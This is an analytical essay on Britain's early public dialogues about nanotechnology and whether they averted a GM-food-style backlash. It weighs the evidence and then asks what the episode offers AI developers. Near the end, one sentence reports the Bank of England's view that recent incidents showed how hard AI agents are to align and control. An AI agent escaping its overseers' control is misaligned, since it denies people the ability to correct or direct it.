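# Nanotechnology's attempt to avoid a GM food backlash, and what it offers AI developers seeking public trust

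## The GM food dispute and the case for early public debate on nanotechnology

Upstream engagement is dialogue with the public about a technology early in its research, before major applications or controversy. British scientists, officials and social researchers took up the idea in the early 2000s and tested it on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at close to the scale of atoms. European consumers, retailers and governments had rejected genetically modified (GM) food in the late 1990s, and people with a stake in nanotechnology feared a similar backlash. In 2004 Britain's national academies of science and engineering recommended a public debate on nanotechnology while the major decisions about it were still open. A series of public dialogues followed, and no comparable backlash came. Some people now cite the episode as a model for developers of artificial intelligence.

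The case for early public debate on nanotechnology starts from the partly true claim that GM food failed because nobody consulted the public until it was too late.

### The GM backlash

The first major GM crops, which carried added genes that let them survive a weedkiller or resist insects, reached Britain at a bad time. Mad cow disease (bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or BSE) had been spreading in British cattle since the 1980s, and ministers had repeatedly told the public that beef was safe. In March 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. Later that year GM soya, developed by the American company Monsanto, began arriving at European ports. Exporters did not separate it from ordinary soya, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained it.

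In the summer of 1998, Monsanto ran a newspaper advertising campaign to win the British over to GM food. Support fell anyway, and that autumn a leaked memo from the company's own pollster described a continuing collapse. The advertisements may not have caused the fall. In August, a scientist, Arpad Pusztai, had said on television that GM potatoes harmed rats, a claim that other scientists then attacked.

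In the first half of 1999, Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's, Tesco and other retailers promised to remove GM ingredients from their own-brand food. In June the governments of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals until the European Union tightened its rules. The EU authorised no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004.

The British government did not hold its national debate on GM, GM Nation?, until the summer of 2003. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon (2007), in *Moving engagement “upstream”?*, conclude that it did not fully meet its objectives. They attribute this to organisational, financial and political constraints, and to open events that drew many people who had already made up their minds. Critics added that by then the debate could no longer change the direction of GM research or the commitments that companies and institutions had made.

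### Competing explanations

Tait (2018), in *Risk Governance of Genetically Modified Crops in Europe*, finds very little agreement on what the failures in the GM food dispute were, or on where and why they arose. People have offered at least six explanations: public ignorance, scares spread by the media and campaigners, distrust of regulators, the lack of any benefit to shoppers, corporate control of food, and consultation that came too late. Early engagement would help with some of these problems but would hardly affect others.

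*From Bio to Nano*, a study by Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues from Lancaster University and the think tank Demos, offers the most useful evidence for sorting them. It draws on ten interviews from early 2004 with people who had made GM policy or fought over it, including research-council heads, regulators, an industry scientist and campaigners.

Kearnes and colleagues found that, with few exceptions, official and expert bodies in the late 1980s and early 1990s attributed opposition to GM crops to a lack of knowledge. The view that people oppose a technology for this reason, and that informing them will win them over, is known as the deficit model. These bodies assumed that the public was asking the same question as the scientists, how big the risk was, and getting the answer wrong. If that were true, a good information campaign would be the remedy, and Monsanto's should have helped.

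Several of the scientists interviewed blamed campaigners and a sensational press instead. Nigel Poole, formerly chief bioscientist at the company Zeneca, said people "were being fed downright lies". The timing does not fit this explanation well, at least for the campaigners. Greenpeace protested against the first soya shipment in 1996, but its British office then argued for a long time about whether to do more. Friends of the Earth took up the issue only in 1998. Kearnes and colleagues conclude that the national groups were following public unease that small local networks had already begun to express. They base this partly on their own experience of the campaigns, and they say much less about newspapers. Early engagement would be a poor defence against a hostile press in any case. One official told Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon that opening a dialogue might give the media something to seize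 on.

The Lancaster study is strongest on distrust of regulators. The problem was how little the regulators could consider, rather than lax regulation. Tait (2018), in *Risk Governance of Genetically Modified Crops*, describes GM crops as the first technology of their kind to face precautionary regulation from the earliest stages. But under a 1990 European directive, Britain's Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment assessed each GM crop separately, for direct harm to health or the environment. John Beringer, a former chair of the committee, told the interviewers that approving any one crop was easy, because one insect-resistant variety on a small part of British farmland would do little harm to insects or birds. The effect could be enormous if every farmer grew such crops, but there was no mechanism for adding the effects together. Julie Hill, another former member, said the committee's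 conditions for field trials were so strict that the trials gave no idea of what would happen at commercial scale.

Many people's worries fell outside the committee's remit. They thought that companies and ministers had already decided, that they would lose the choice of what to eat, that GM food was unnatural, and that a few corporations would control the food supply. Since safety was the only official ground for objection, people argued about safety in place of these other concerns, which official assurances that a crop was safe did not address. Beringer complained that ministers used the committee to avoid making decisions themselves.

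The best argument for early engagement is that it could have brought these concerns into the open while the rules were still being drafted. It could not have settled them, because a public meeting can record that people dislike corporate control of seeds, but somebody with power over patents or competition policy has to act on it. The lack of benefit to shoppers was a separate problem, which a company could have discovered through ordinary market research. Weedkiller-tolerant soya helped farmers but gave shoppers nothing they could notice. Zeneca's GM tomato purée, which was clearly labelled and cheaper than its rivals, sold well in British supermarkets from 1996 until the backlash reached it too.

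Britain consulted the public early on GM crops, contrary to the usual account that consultation came too late. In 1994, two years before the soya shipments, the Science Museum and a government research council held a consensus conference on plant biotechnology, where a panel of ordinary citizens questioned experts for three days and wrote up their conclusions. The government followed with a National Biotechnology Conference in 1997. Kearnes and colleagues note that neither event left room for the wider social questions or fed into any visible policy process. Denmark is stronger evidence that early debate need not produce acceptance. It had a well-established practice of public debate on gene technology, yet its government was one of the five that moved to block approvals in 1999. The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that Britain lacked consultation that could address the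 questions people cared about and whose results somebody had to act on.

### The idea of upstream engagement

Wilsdon and Willis (2004) made the best-known British argument for early public debate in *See-through Science*, a Demos pamphlet. They acknowledge an "enormous intellectual debt" to the Lancaster researchers, and James Wilsdon is an author of both the pamphlet and the Lancaster work. The account of what went wrong with GM and the proposed remedy are therefore not independent.

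Wilsdon and Willis describe three phases in how British science dealt with the public. From 1985, after a Royal Society report by Walter Bodmer, scientists tried to raise public understanding, which in practice meant the deficit model. After BSE and GM, a House of Lords committee detected "a new mood for dialogue" in 2000, and consultations, focus groups and citizens' juries multiplied. (In a citizens' jury, a small group of residents hears witnesses over several sessions and then writes recommendations.) But most of these exercises began when a technology was nearly ready for use, and asked only about its risks. Wilsdon and Willis wanted a third phase that would begin earlier and ask why this technology should be developed and not another, who needs it, who controls it and who benefits.

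Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon define upstream engagement as dialogue and deliberation among the people a potentially controversial technology affects, held while research on it is still young and "in advance of significant applications or social controversy". GM Nation? doesn't fit this definition because it came after both. The deficit model doesn't fit either, because information flows only one way. But the definition doesn't exclude public relations, since a company could hold an early and courteous dialogue with no intention of changing anything. A campaigner whom Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon interviewed added the missing condition that in a real dialogue "you're changing as a consequence".

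The theoretical case for starting early rests on a dilemma described by the British scholar David Collingridge. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, companies have built factories, other industries have come to depend on the technology, and change has become slow and expensive. Large scale, long lead times and inflexible designs make the problem worse. Early engagement cannot remove the dilemma, since the public is no better than experts at foreseeing the effects of something that does not yet exist. The more modest hope is that a wide range of people, looking at a technology before the money is committed, might notice which parts would be hard to undo.

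Wilsdon and Willis support this hope with the example of human embryology and genetics. British public debate on these subjects began with the Warnock committee in the 1980s and kept pace with the science, and the politics went far better than for GM crops. The example is suggestive, but embryo research also promised treatments for infertility and inherited disease, an obvious benefit that GM soya lacked. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon warn that debating rival visions of the future may divide people more deeply than debating an actual product. They also think the river metaphor is misleading, because technologies do not follow a fixed path from laboratory to shop, and they would prefer a continuing cycle of dialogue to a single early event.

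### Nanotechnology and the 2004 report

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre. Below about 100 nanometres, a material's chemical and electrical properties can change, and nanotechnology uses those changes in products such as coatings, electronics and medicines. The most immediate fear was that tiny manufactured particles might be toxic in ways that larger pieces of the same substance are not. A more spectacular fear, known as "grey goo", was that self-replicating machines might consume everything around them. In 2003 the ETC Group, a campaign group that had been involved in the GM dispute, called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials.

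In June 2003 the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Corporate Watch (2004), a campaign group critical of big business, wrote that he wanted to "park" the controversy by having eminent scientists declare the technology safe. Some of the 24 people whom Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon interviewed between August 2004 and January 2005 had expected much the same, because the academies had supported nuclear power and GM crops in the past.

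The membership of the working group changed some of their minds. Ann Dowling, a Cambridge professor of mechanical engineering, chaired it, and its members included the philosopher Onora O'Neill, the environmentalist Jonathon Porritt, Deirdre Hutton of the National Consumer Council and the social scientist Nick Pidgeon, as well as scientists and engineers. Pidgeon later co-wrote the study of the inquiry, so the study's favourable verdict comes partly from an insider. The group took written and oral evidence, held workshops with industry, regulators and campaigners, and published the evidence it collected. The inquiry also drew in the National Consumer Council, which had not looked at nanotechnology before, and Friends of the Earth, which had done little on it.

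The group also sought the views of ordinary people, which was unusual for the academies. In a national survey, only 29 per cent had heard of nanotechnology and 19 per cent could define it in any way. Of those who could, 68 per cent expected it to improve life and 4 per cent expected it to make life worse. The group then ran two workshops, which gave a rather different picture. Participants heard about the technology and some scenarios for its future, and could question a scientist. They liked the possible benefits but worried about long-term risks and who would be in control. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon put more weight on the workshops because participants had a chance to think and talk. That seems generally right to me, but two workshops are a small sample, and when people know almost nothing about a subject, whoever writes the briefing has a large influence on what they say.

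The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* on 29 July 2004. Its 21 recommendations cover industrial uses, health and environmental effects, regulation, social and ethical issues, and public dialogue. The report's working group judged that most nanotechnologies posed no new safety risks and that nearly all the concern lay with manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes that are free to move rather than fixed inside a material. It called for urgent research on these. It also asked the government to fund a public dialogue, make ethics part of the training of research students, and set up a standing group to look for potential problems in other new technologies.

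The working group considered most nanotechnology to be still "upstream" in three senses:

- **Investment:** funders had yet to make many of the important decisions about research money and facilities.
- **Impacts:** the more radical effects were hypothetical, or depended on nanotechnology combining with other technologies.
- **Public attitudes:** the subject had hardly appeared in the British media or in public discussion, so few people had fixed opinions.

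This was a fair description of the field as a whole, but it was least accurate for the most pressing worry, free nanoparticles. Some cosmetics on sale in 2004 already contained them, so the debate about those products was starting after they had reached the market.

### Shaping research or protecting it

Supporters of early dialogue wanted it for different reasons. Some wanted the public to influence which research went ahead and for whose benefit. Others wanted to protect nanotechnology from the kind of opposition GM food had met. A scientist on the working group told Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon that new technologies "need public acceptance otherwise they just won't take off". Some interviewees saw a chance to "get in first" and educate people before they got their ideas from science fiction. An academic worried that early engagement could become a way of telling people they had had their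 say and everything was all right. Lawrence, writing for Corporate Watch, dismisses the whole method as an exercise in corporate social responsibility.

Both motives appear in the government's ten-year science strategy of 2004, which Wilsdon and Willis quote. In it, the government promised to enable public debate "upstream" in the development of technologies, because further downstream, technologies ready for use might be "held back by public scepticism brought about through poor engagement". Wilsdon and Willis read this as a wish to remove obstacles to innovation.

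In HM Government's *Response to the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering report* (2005), ministers accepted the recommendation for a public dialogue. They described engagement as a matter of understanding the public's "aspirations and concerns", and warned that neglecting social and safety questions "could delay or foreclose opportunities to realise the potential benefits" or mean missing chances to avoid harm. They also reused, almost word for word, a sentence in which Lord Sainsbury had welcomed the academies' findings the year before, but replaced his statement that debate must take place "upstream" with "at an early stage". The change may only have been for plainer English, but Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon thought the absence of "upstream" from the response was significant because the academies had used the word so often.

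The two aims can coexist for a while, since a government may sincerely want to hear people's concerns and also hope that listening will calm the public. They conflict when the public asks for something that would slow or redirect the technology. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon doubted that one exercise could serve both aims, and thought GM Nation? had already suffered from incompatible objectives. They also saw a risk of a new deficit model, in which officials would blame opposition on a lack of early engagement, as they had once blamed it on a lack of knowledge. Success also differs between the aims, because a sponsor who wants protection can be satisfied if no opposition appears, while one who wants the public to shape research must be able to show that a decision changed.

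## The UK nanotechnology dialogues and whether they prevented a backlash

In August 2005, a year after the academies had asked for a public dialogue, the British government published a programme for public engagement on nanotechnology. Several of its six aims concerned listening. Citizens and scientists would explore their hopes and worries together, and institutions would respond to what they heard. The fourth aim was to "establish and maintain public confidence in the development of technologies" by understanding people's concerns and showing how those concerns had affected regulation. The programme was therefore meant both to protect nanotechnology and to let the public shape it.

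Most of the programme consisted of activities the government did not fund. It paid for three projects and named seven other activities that it considered relevant. Researchers from Lancaster University and Demos had begun one of the seven in January 2004, before the academies reported, and another, a citizens' jury called NanoJury UK, had already finished its meetings. One of the three funded projects, the Nanotechnology Engagement Group, existed to study the others. *Democratic technologies?* (Gavelin, Wilson and Doubleday, 2007) gives its findings and is the fullest account of what happened. Its criticisms carry more weight than its praise because the people behind it were not independent of the work they studied. Gavelin and Wilson worked for Involve, an organisation that promotes public participation, Doubleday had helped to run the jury, and the group's members included organisers of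 several other projects.

### NanoJury UK

Greenpeace UK and Cambridge University's Nanoscience Centre proposed the jury, researchers at Newcastle University ran it, and the *Guardian* joined as media partner. Sixteen residents of Calderdale, in West Yorkshire, served as jurors. The organisers found them by writing to people on the electoral register and asking youth and community workers for suggestions, because they wanted people policy-makers rarely hear from.

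The jurors first spent eight evenings on young people, exclusion and crime in their area, a subject they had chosen themselves, and then ten sessions of two and a half hours each on nanotechnology. Six witnesses came from universities, industry and campaign groups. Each spoke for up to 15 minutes, left the room while the jurors worked out questions with a facilitator, and returned to answer them. A panel representing different interests chose the witnesses, and a panel of scientists checked the evidence for accuracy and balance. The jury cost £45,000 in cash, plus a good deal of unpaid work by the Newcastle staff.

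The jurors agreed unanimously on six groups of recommendations:

- A committee that includes members of the public should decide when publicly funded research needs a public jury. For privately funded research, a jury should look at the ethical, social and environmental effects at the outset.
- The government should be more open about where it spends public money on nanotechnology.
- It should support nanotechnologies that bring jobs to Britain, through education, training and research.
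- Public money should go to long-term problems such as health and the environment, with incentives and conditions for private companies.
- Manufacturers should label all manufactured nanoparticles in plain English, and test them for safety as if they were new substances.
- Scientists should learn to communicate better, and should visit schools.

Fourteen further recommendations had only minority support. Of the unanimous recommendations, only the fifth depends on anything specific to nanotechnology. Most of the others could apply to almost any new technology, and participants in the 1994 consensus conference on plant biotechnology had said similar things.

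The organisers launched the recommendations in London in September 2005, with three jurors present. A representative of the Nanotechnology Issues Dialogue Group, which coordinated policy across government departments, promised a formal response. According to Gavelin and colleagues, the response had still not arrived in 2007.

Singh, who worked on the jury as a researcher, adds a criticism of its design in *The UK Nanojury as 'upstream' public engagement*. The jurors helped to choose the witnesses in the first half, but the organisers chose them in the second, which left the jurors with "little more than a passive role". He also objects that most of the scientists and officials paid attention only to the discussions of nanotechnology. The jurors had spent six weeks on crime and young people, which they cared about more, and the experts showed little interest in learning from them.

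### The other projects and what they cost

| Project | Who took part | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| NanoJury UK | 16 jurors | £45,000 |
| Small Talk | More than 1,200 people at 20 events | £49,900 |
| Nanodialogues | About 80 people, including scientists, in four experiments | £210,000 |
| Nanotechnology, Risk and Sustainability | Five focus groups, then 12 members of the public with 12 scientists | £226,000 |

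Small Talk helped science festivals and similar bodies hold discussions of nanotechnology. It reached by far the most people, but most of the early events were lectures or panel debates with questions at the end. Apart from school groups, who had to attend, the audiences were mainly people who already liked science. They were more favourable to nanotechnology than participants elsewhere, probably more because of who came than because of the events themselves.

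Nanodialogues tied each of its four experiments to an institution that might use the results. In the first, 13 people from east London met on three Saturdays to advise the Environment Agency on using nanoparticles to clean up contaminated land. They recommended against using them until more was known about the long-term effects. The other three experiments dealt with research council funding, clean water in Zimbabwe, and consumer products made by Unilever.

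The Lancaster and Demos project, Nanotechnology, Risk and Sustainability, began in 2004. People in its focus groups grew more worried as they learned about particular uses, such as nanoparticles in food and cosmetics. *Governing at the Nanoscale* (Kearnes, Macnaghten and Wilsdon, 2006) describes the project's last stage, a day at the Natural History Museum when 12 nanoscientists talked with 12 members of the focus groups. The project produced no formal recommendations.

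The four budgets add up to about £531,000. Richard Jones, a physicist who chaired the Nanotechnology Engagement Group, mentions a single £50 million nanotechnology initiative of the research councils in his chapter of *The road ahead*, a collection edited by Stilgoe. The four projects cost about 1 per cent of that. Europe spent more than $1.2 billion on nanotechnology research in 2005. Less than £531,000 went on dialogue, because the most expensive project also paid for fieldwork in laboratories and for the interviews about the GM dispute.

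### What institutions did with the results

Participants in the different projects held similar views. They were hopeful about nanotechnology's uses in medicine, energy and the environment. They worried less about particular hazards than about who would benefit and whether government and industry could manage hazards that nobody yet understood. They wanted more openness and more public involvement, though few wanted to make the decisions themselves. One participant told the Engagement Group that this "would be a step too far".

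When Gavelin and colleagues finished their report, only the Environment Agency had formally responded to any of the projects. Two research councils were still drafting a response, which they later issued. Participedia's *Nanodialogues Public Engagement on Nanotechnology (UK)* is more favourable. It reports that the agency changed how it regulated nanoparticles in the environment, and that the results were used in an exercise to set priorities for £1.5 million of research funding. Its account relies on a case study by Sciencewise, the government programme that paid for most of Nanodialogues, and doesn't specify which rule changed.

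The dialogues were only weakly linked to decisions, for several reasons. The government's science office was the main funder, but many recommendations were for the environment department, which had little part in planning most of the projects. Officials often expected something like an opinion poll, or findings that would fit a policy already in preparation, but received broad views about how to govern science. Many had no time to attend and assumed they could read the report afterwards. Gavelin and colleagues therefore recommended that institutions reply formally, within a reasonable time, and explain what they would and would not take forward and why. One participant said that even a reply rejecting the group's suggestions would count as a success, provided somebody had considered them.

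The dialogues' clearest effects were on the people who took part. Of the 19 participants the Engagement Group interviewed, 17 thought taking part had been worthwhile, although satisfied participants may have been more likely to volunteer for an interview. One scientist recalled that a woman asked whether she should use sunscreen containing nanoparticles on her children, and that none of the scientists could answer. That scientist later wrote a grant proposal to study how cells respond to nanoparticles.

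A later exercise was much more closely tied to a decision. In spring 2008 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council was about to invite proposals for research on nanotechnology in healthcare, and had to choose which topics to cover. It recruited 22 members of the public in each of London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea, and each group met twice to discuss six possible topics. Participants ranked early diagnosis and targeted drug delivery highest, because they preferred technologies that would give people more control over their own health. Devices that would both diagnose and treat a condition made them uneasy for the same reason. Antimicrobial surfaces, regenerative medicine and new drug development ranked lower. The council's call for proposals covered early diagnosis and drug delivery.

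Jones, who tells this story in Stilgoe's collection, was the council's senior adviser on nanotechnology, so he is well informed but not neutral. He says the dialogue had a significant influence on the decision. But the council had also consulted academics, doctors and companies, and an expert committee made the final recommendation, so it is hard to know whether the experts would have chosen differently without the dialogue. The six topics had also come from experts, so the council gave up little by following the public's preferences among them. Even so, this is the best example in the British dialogues of a funder acting on a preference expressed by members of the public.

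### Why no backlash came

No large public backlash against nanotechnology followed. In *Anticipating public reactions to emerging sciences and technologies*, a 2018 post on the blog Making Science Public, Brigitte Nerlich observed that the outcry academics had anticipated never came, "despite of (or because of)" all the engagement. Her wording leaves open whether the engagement prevented it.

The dialogues could have prevented a backlash only by reassuring a large part of the public, changing the technology and its regulation, or influencing the people who might have led the opposition. They are very unlikely to have reassured much of the public, because a few thousand people at most took part, and only about two hundred of them did more than attend a single event. Gavelin and colleagues found "no evidence" that the projects had built public confidence, even among the participants. The dialogues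 are also unlikely to have changed the technology and its regulation, since institutions did so little with the results.

The third is more plausible. Greenpeace had protested against GM soya, but it helped pay for a citizens' jury on nanotechnology. Anthony Seaton, a medical scientist who had sat on the academies' working group, recalled in the Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark?* (2009) that opposing sides had been forming before the 2004 report, and that the main anxieties eased after it. But Seaton was assessing his own work, and he credited the report, not the dialogues that followed. Greenpeace may also have cooperated because it saw less to oppose in nanotechnology than in GM crops.

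The lack of a backlash can also be explained without the dialogues. Andrew Maynard, who has since argued that nanotechnology got it right, wrote in the same 2009 collection that it had had "a fairly easy ride so far". Public awareness was still low, progress had been gradual, and nobody had died. Debbie Perry, a participant in Nanodialogues, was disappointed afterwards to find nothing about the subject in the newspapers, which is evidence against the idea that the dialogues worked by informing the country. But low awareness cannot be the whole explanation, because one alarming story could have ended it. Part of the calm may also have come from companies keeping awareness low instead of engaging the public. A contributor from a pharmaceutical company told the Responsible Nano Forum that the industry had moved from openness to "fear of the public finding out" that its products used nanotechnology.

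Nanotechnology also gave people no single thing to oppose. *Governing at the Nanoscale* points out that GM was a particular kind of application, while nanotechnology is a catch-all for many products and processes. A campaigner could ask a supermarket to stop selling GM food, but no equivalent demand covered sunscreen, computer chips and the Marks & Spencer socks that came up at one Small Talk event. Priest (2009), in *Risk Communication for Nanobiotechnology*, argues that some technologies attract concern because they seem to offend widely shared values, whatever their measured risk, and that nanotechnology lacked this "cultural resonance". Together with the absence of any known injury, this seems the most convincing explanation, because it also explains why awareness stayed low.

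Safety research and regulation deserve less credit than they might seem to. The academies called for urgent research on free nanoparticles, but Jones writes in *Five years on from the Royal Society report* (Soft Machines) that the government missed the chance to make a small, focused investment early. A useful body of research developed later, but in the meantime unanswered questions about toxicity dominated public discussion and crowded out the longer-term issues that the dialogues were supposed to raise.

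### Whether a backlash was ever likely

All these explanations hold only if there was a serious danger to avert. The Dutch researcher Arie Rip questioned whether there was in *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006). By a folk theory he means a pattern that people in a field think they have noticed and act on without testing it scientifically. His example is the belief that GM had reached an impasse and that nanotechnology would too unless its supporters behaved differently.

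Jones summarises the paper in *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, on Soft Machines. One folk theory is that new technologies go from "wow to yuck", as early enthusiasm turns into revulsion. Rip thought this misdescribed even the history of GM, and doubted that the public was so fickle. A second is the "hype cycle", in which inflated expectations lead to disappointment and then to modest, useful products. Rip considered it a plausible story that people had mistaken for an empirical finding. A third is that the public is frightened of nanotechnology. Surveys had found much less fear than nanotechnologists assumed, yet many insiders dreaded a film of *Prey*, Michael Crichton's thriller about a swarm of tiny machines, because they thought it would set off a revolt. Rip called this fear of the public's fear "nanophobia-phobia".

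Rip published this in 2006, before anyone knew whether there would be a backlash, so the later calm could not have influenced his argument. The academies' 2004 survey supports him, since it found widespread ignorance of nanotechnology but little fear of it. But people who are calm about something they have barely heard of may not stay calm, and the worries that emerged in the focus groups could have become a dispute if a product had hurt someone. Rip gives good reason to think that the danger of a backlash was smaller than insiders believed, though he cannot show that it was negligible.

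### Comparisons and missing evidence

If early dialogue prevented a backlash in Britain, countries that did less of it should have seen more public opposition. Nick Pidgeon, also from the academies' working group, said in 2009 that the United States was only beginning to catch up with Britain on engagement. Yet Priest found that nanotechnology had attracted little popular attention there either. The comparison is imperfect because the American government was by then funding its own experiments in engagement. Americans had also mostly accepted GM food, so they were less likely to turn against nanotechnology anyway.

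France is a difficult case for the view that dialogue calms people. It held a national public debate on nanotechnology in 2009 and 2010, and protesters disrupted the meetings. Some objected to the debate itself, which they saw as a way to win acceptance for decisions the state had already made. A supporter of upstream engagement could answer that the French debate came too late and was badly designed. That may be right, but the theory can't be tested if its supporters credit engagement whenever a country stays calm and blame bad engagement whenever a debate is disrupted.

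Researchers could have gathered better evidence. Regular surveys in several countries, starting before the dialogues, could have shown whether awareness and trust changed differently where governments consulted early. Interviews with supermarkets, newspaper editors and campaign groups would have been even more useful, because their decisions had turned unease about GM into a boycott. Researchers could have asked them whether they knew about the dialogues and whether that affected what they did. The Engagement Group interviewed organisers, officials and participants, which suited its aim of improving engagement but could not show whether the dialogues prevented a backlash. A serious accident would have been the most informative test, because it would have shown whether countries with early dialogue coped better, but fortunately none occurred.

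On the available evidence, the dialogues probably made little difference to whether a backlash came. The 2004 report and the early involvement of campaigners may have helped somewhat.

### The dispute over the aim

Critics think the approach became the new deficit model that Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon had feared, one that attributes public opposition to a lack of engagement instead of a lack of knowledge. Officials still treated the opposition as the problem and looked only for a better way to deal with it. Singh warns that upstream engagement can provide a "veneer" of public involvement, and mentions a university that advertised for a public engagement officer to do public relations for stem-cell researchers. Priest remarks that democratic engagement can be hard to tell from market research or propaganda in practice.

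Some of the approach's advocates came to agree with much of this. In *Why should we promote public engagement with science?*, Stilgoe, Lock and Wilsdon (2014) admit that people like themselves "could be accused of over-promising". They say institutions keep reinventing the deficit model and often use dialogue to win trust for a course they have already chosen. Wilsdon had co-written the pamphlet that popularised upstream engagement and Stilgoe had run Nanodialogues, so neither had reason to exaggerate the failure.

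Practitioners reply that preventing controversy was never the proper aim. For Brian Wynne, a Lancaster sociologist who worked on these projects, the purpose of upstream engagement is to open the assumptions behind research to question, including who it is for. Nerlich quotes him as insisting that it is "emphatically not" about predicting a technology's effects early in order to manage them. Gavelin and colleagues likewise say that their finding on public confidence is no criticism of the projects, since none had set out to build confidence.

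This is a fair defence of the practitioners, but it does not apply to the government, which had made public confidence one of its six aims. People who say that dialogue was never supposed to prevent a backlash also cannot take credit for the absence of one. They have to point instead to decisions that the public changed, and in Britain the only well-documented one is the healthcare funding call of 2008.

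## Whether the nanotechnology lesson carries over to AI

### Who has drawn the comparison

People were looking to GM food and nanotechnology for lessons about AI several years before ChatGPT. In *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017), the World Economic Forum asked what lessons GM organisms offered for AI, and took its lessons from nanotechnology. In September 2018 Jim Al-Khalili, a physicist and the newly elected president of the British Science Association, warned of "a real danger of a public backlash against AI" that could resemble the one against GM.

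Al-Khalili wanted scientists to engage the public so that political leaders would take an interest. As Laursen (2018) reports in *Why a Top Scientist Thinks AI Could Face a Massive Public Backlash*, he thought regulation might otherwise come too late. The public sector would then not use AI to its full potential, and inequality might grow. He mainly feared losing AI's benefits, so he was closer to those who wanted dialogue to protect nanotechnology than to those who wanted the public to shape it.

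Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley made the fullest case for applying the lesson to AI in a 2023 commentary in *Nature Nanotechnology*, which they summarised for The Conversation. They argue that nanotechnology "got it right" by involving a wide range of people, many of whom knew little about the science. Their examples are mostly American: a federal initiative that brought together researchers, activists and policymakers, a 2003 law that made broad participation part of the research programme, and international work on standards. They say AI has been much more exclusive, with the White House mainly consulting the heads of AI companies and Senate hearings favouring technical experts.

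This claim is more plausible than the British one about public dialogue, because most of the people in Maynard and Dudley's examples belonged to organisations that could support or oppose the technology. But Maynard and Dudley offer little evidence that involving these people caused the success. Maynard was also judging a field he had helped to run, and he was less satisfied at the time. When Hansen, Maynard and colleagues published *Late lessons from early warnings for nanotechnology* (2008), Hansen said that "stakeholders and the public are not being fully engaged", and Maynard said of getting nanotechnology right that "we are not there yet". Maynard and Dudley also mention public protests during this period and a bombing campaign by environmental extremists against nanotechnology researchers.

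In 2025 the sociologist Alondra Nelson made a related proposal in *Science*, modelled on genomics. In the 1990s the Human Genome Project set aside money for research on its ethical, legal and social implications. Nelson wants the same for AI, with sustained funding, rigorous evidence, ethical research built into the work, and community engagement at the centre. Brigitte Nerlich discusses the proposal sympathetically in Making Science Public's *Participation at the core*, but lists three obstacles that genomics didn't face to the same degree: private companies control AI, they develop it very fast, and the most important choices are mathematical.

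### The argument in four premises

The argument that AI developers should copy nanotechnology needs four premises:

1. GM food failed because the public was consulted too late.
2. Nanotechnology was spared because the public was consulted early.
3. AI is alike in the ways that matter.
4. Developers can do what public bodies did.

The first is only partly true, since Britain held early consultations but gave them no power to affect anything. The second is probably false of the public dialogues, though the early involvement of campaigners may have helped a little. The fourth depends on what developers are able and willing to do.

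The third premise is that AI faces a real danger of a backlash, as GM food did, and is still new enough for early engagement, as nanotechnology was in 2004. These claims are in tension, because the best evidence that a backlash is coming would be that many people already dislike the technology, and by then it is late to start engaging them.

### How far upstream AI still is

The academies' 2004 report called most nanotechnology "upstream" because funders had not yet committed much of the money, the larger effects were hypothetical, and few people had fixed opinions. In late 2026, funders have already committed much of the money for AI, some of its larger effects are still hypothetical while others are not, and many people have fixed opinions about it.

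The Bank of England expects hyperscalers, the technology firms that run the largest cloud data centres, to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is more than double the 2025 figure and about 8 per cent of all bonds from investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It is also about 250 times what Europe spent on nanotechnology research in 2005. Bond issuance and research spending are different measures, but adjusting for that would not close a gap this large.

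The money companies have already promised matters more for early engagement than the money they have borrowed. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that this potential exposure is just over $4 trillion when leases, purchase commitments and guarantees are added to existing debt. Collingridge thought commitments like these made a technology slow and expensive to change. They also involve lenders and suppliers who would lose money if plans changed. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warns that trouble in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. Some choices remain open because companies have not built everything they plan to. A fall in investors' confidence could reopen more choices than any public dialogue would.

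A large minority of Americans already use AI at work. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu et al., 2026), a survey of 38,375 adults in the summer of 2026, found that 45 per cent of workers used AI for their jobs at least once a month. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) puts weekly use at 28 per cent, citing a study by Gallup and two partners. The effects so far are modest for most people and large for a few. In *AI and Time at Work*, 9 per cent of workers said AI saved them at least eight hours a week, and this group accounted for over half of all the hours saved. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent AI users surveyed by Gallup spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in how much they collaborate or in mental effort.

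As with nanotechnology in 2004, the effects of AI that people worry about most, mass unemployment and loss of control, still lie mainly in the future. The resemblance is weakening because there is now some evidence about control, and nobody had comparable evidence about grey goo. The Bank of England reports that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control AI agents, and it counts this among the growing risks to the financial system.

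In the academies' survey, 29 per cent of people had heard of nanotechnology. When NBC News (2026) polled 1,000 registered American voters in March, only 1 per cent did not recognise AI or were unsure how they felt about it. Forty-six per cent had negative feelings about AI, 26 per cent had positive ones, and 57 per cent thought its risks outweighed its benefits.

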